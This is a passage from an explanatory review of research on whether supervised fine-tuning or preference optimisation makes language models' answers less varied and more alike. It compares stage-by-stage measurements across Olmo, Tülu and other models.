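| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 bits | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 bits | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 bits | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT moved all three models most of the way toward the common answers. Preference optimisation then moved the two Olmo models slightly closer to them and Tülu slightly further away.

The base models' scores exaggerate the effect of SFT, because base models continue text rather than answer requests, and many of their continuations are odd. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities directly. The base models favoured popular answers such as "oak" before any grader had scored an answer. Given about six popular answers in each category, they ranked the most popular one first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest model, SFT left that share at 68% and mainly raised the favourite's probability.

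*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also finds that answers are already very similar after SFT, and considers whether SFT causes the similarity or reveals a tendency the base model already had. Its main evidence is that answers to most requests had an average similarity above 0.7 at that stage. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas can easily reach that score, so Parikh's exact matches are stronger evidence.

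Models' convergence on "oak" doesn't show whether they maximise a score or satisfice, which means taking the first acceptable answer. Simon expected a satisficer's choice to be hard to predict because it depends on the order of search. But if every model has learned the same order from similar text, satisficers would all choose the same answer.

One habit that preference training did not create is Olmo 3.1 32B's tendency to choose "serendipity" when asked to pick a word. The base model never chose it in 199 answers. After SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%. Preference optimisation halved its share to 7%, and training on verifiable rewards reduced it to 2%. The word was rare in the SFT data, but that data included tool-use examples in which a simulated random-word generator returned it more often than any other word. The habit may have come from those examples, although Parikh did not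 test this by retraining the model without them.

### Evidence against preference training

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the similarity of models' answers to preference optimisation rather than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Liu had models answer TruthfulQA questions ten times each, grouped the answers by the pairs of letters they shared, and counted how often all ten fell into one group. In one model family, this happened on 0% of 200 questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

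These percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions. For Tülu 3, the counts were zero, zero and one. The measure counts only total collapse, so it would miss a model whose answers shrank from eight groups to two. A larger figure, 28.5% for Qwen3-14B against 1.0% for its base model, covers all of that model's post-training and doesn't separate the effects of the individual stages.

Liu's other measurement is better evidence. A model's uncertainty about each next token, measured as entropy, fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after SFT and then to 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for 70% of the drop. Liu also identifies a problem with using repeated sampling to detect errors. If ten answers agree, you can't tell from them whether the model is unsure. On the affected questions, token-level uncertainty still weakly predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.60.

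Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested models on tasks that require varied answers. They asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. GPT-4o nearly always gave the same answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts. Yet when asked to describe the correct distribution of answers, it did so almost perfectly.

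Their error score is the share of probability in the wrong place, so a model that always calls heads on a fair coin scores 0.5. For Olmo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the average error was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after preference optimisation with DPO, and 0.442 after training on verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO each raised the error by about the same amount. But SFT can raise it a lot by itself. In a version of Mistral whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

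Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that preference training makes different models more like each other. When they compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages, the embedding distance between the models' answers fell by about a third, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and then to 0.164 after training on verifiable rewards. In this comparison, the sentence-matching measure and two measures of shared wording also showed the answers becoming more alike, but the models' opening phrases and use of headings became more different. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so shared data may have contributed to the convergence, and the effect might be smaller between models from laboratories with separate data.

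### The examples matter more than the method

SFT does not have to make a model repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues proved that as a model learns to match its training data more closely, the gap in repetitiveness between the two must shrink to zero. They then trained four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate.

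Any training method will narrow a model's answers if its training signal favours one side. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant in the models' answers. After SFT on a small fraction of the data, the models chose that side on nearly every new question.

The models also got worse at taking the other side when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Further training on this identification task alone restored much of the ability while largely preserving the new default. A narrow default therefore need not be permanent, but heavy one-sided training can leave users unable to get the alternatives by asking for them.

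Particular training examples can give a model recognisable habits. One open model kept writing stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this habit to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. A developer could remove such a habit by changing those stories and leave the preference data as it is.

### How much to charge to preference training

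To make the stage measurements comparable, we can express the change at each of the two stages as a share of the total change from the base model to the end of preference optimisation.

| Measurement | Due to SFT | Due to preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, variety of answers, Olmo 3 Think | 94% | 6% |
| The same, Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 38% |
| Parikh, conventional answers, Olmo 3.1 32B | 93% | 7% |
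| The same, Olmo 3 7B | 85% | 15% |
| The same, Tülu 3 8B | all | none |
| Jang and colleagues, failure to choose at random, Olmo 2 | 49% | 51% |
| Liu, uncertainty about the next token | 30% | 70% |

In five of the seven rows, preference optimisation accounts for well under half of the change. The rows measure different things, so they can't meaningfully be averaged, but they do rule out the simple explanation that base models give varied answers until training for human approval makes those answers alike.

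This division probably understates somewhat how much variety preference training removes. SFT comes first and turns a rambling text predictor into something that answers questions, which reduces variety on any measure, so that loss is attributed to SFT. Counting from the end of SFT avoids this. Of the variety that remained at that point, DPO removed about 11% in Think and 37% in Instruct. In Parikh's test, the spread of each model's own one-word answers shrank by 15% and 20% in the two Olmo models and by 2% in Tülu. Preference optimisation therefore reduces variety further, by amounts ranging from barely noticeable to substantial.

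It is less certain whether that effect comes from human approval. Olmo 3's developers built its preference pairs largely with AI models, and a GPT model judged some of them. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured in people may be weaker or stronger in such data. All the models with published stages are also open and fairly small, and leading laboratories train for longer on preferences they don't publish.

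Preference training may also narrow a model's answers indirectly, through SFT. Many of the example answers that Olmo 3 learned to imitate came from GPT-4 and other assistants that had themselves been through RLHF or similar training. If that training had narrowed the assistants' answers, Olmo 3 would have copied the narrowness during SFT, and it would appear in every measurement in the table as an effect of SFT. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with example answers written entirely by people, so these studies can measure only the direct effect of preference training.
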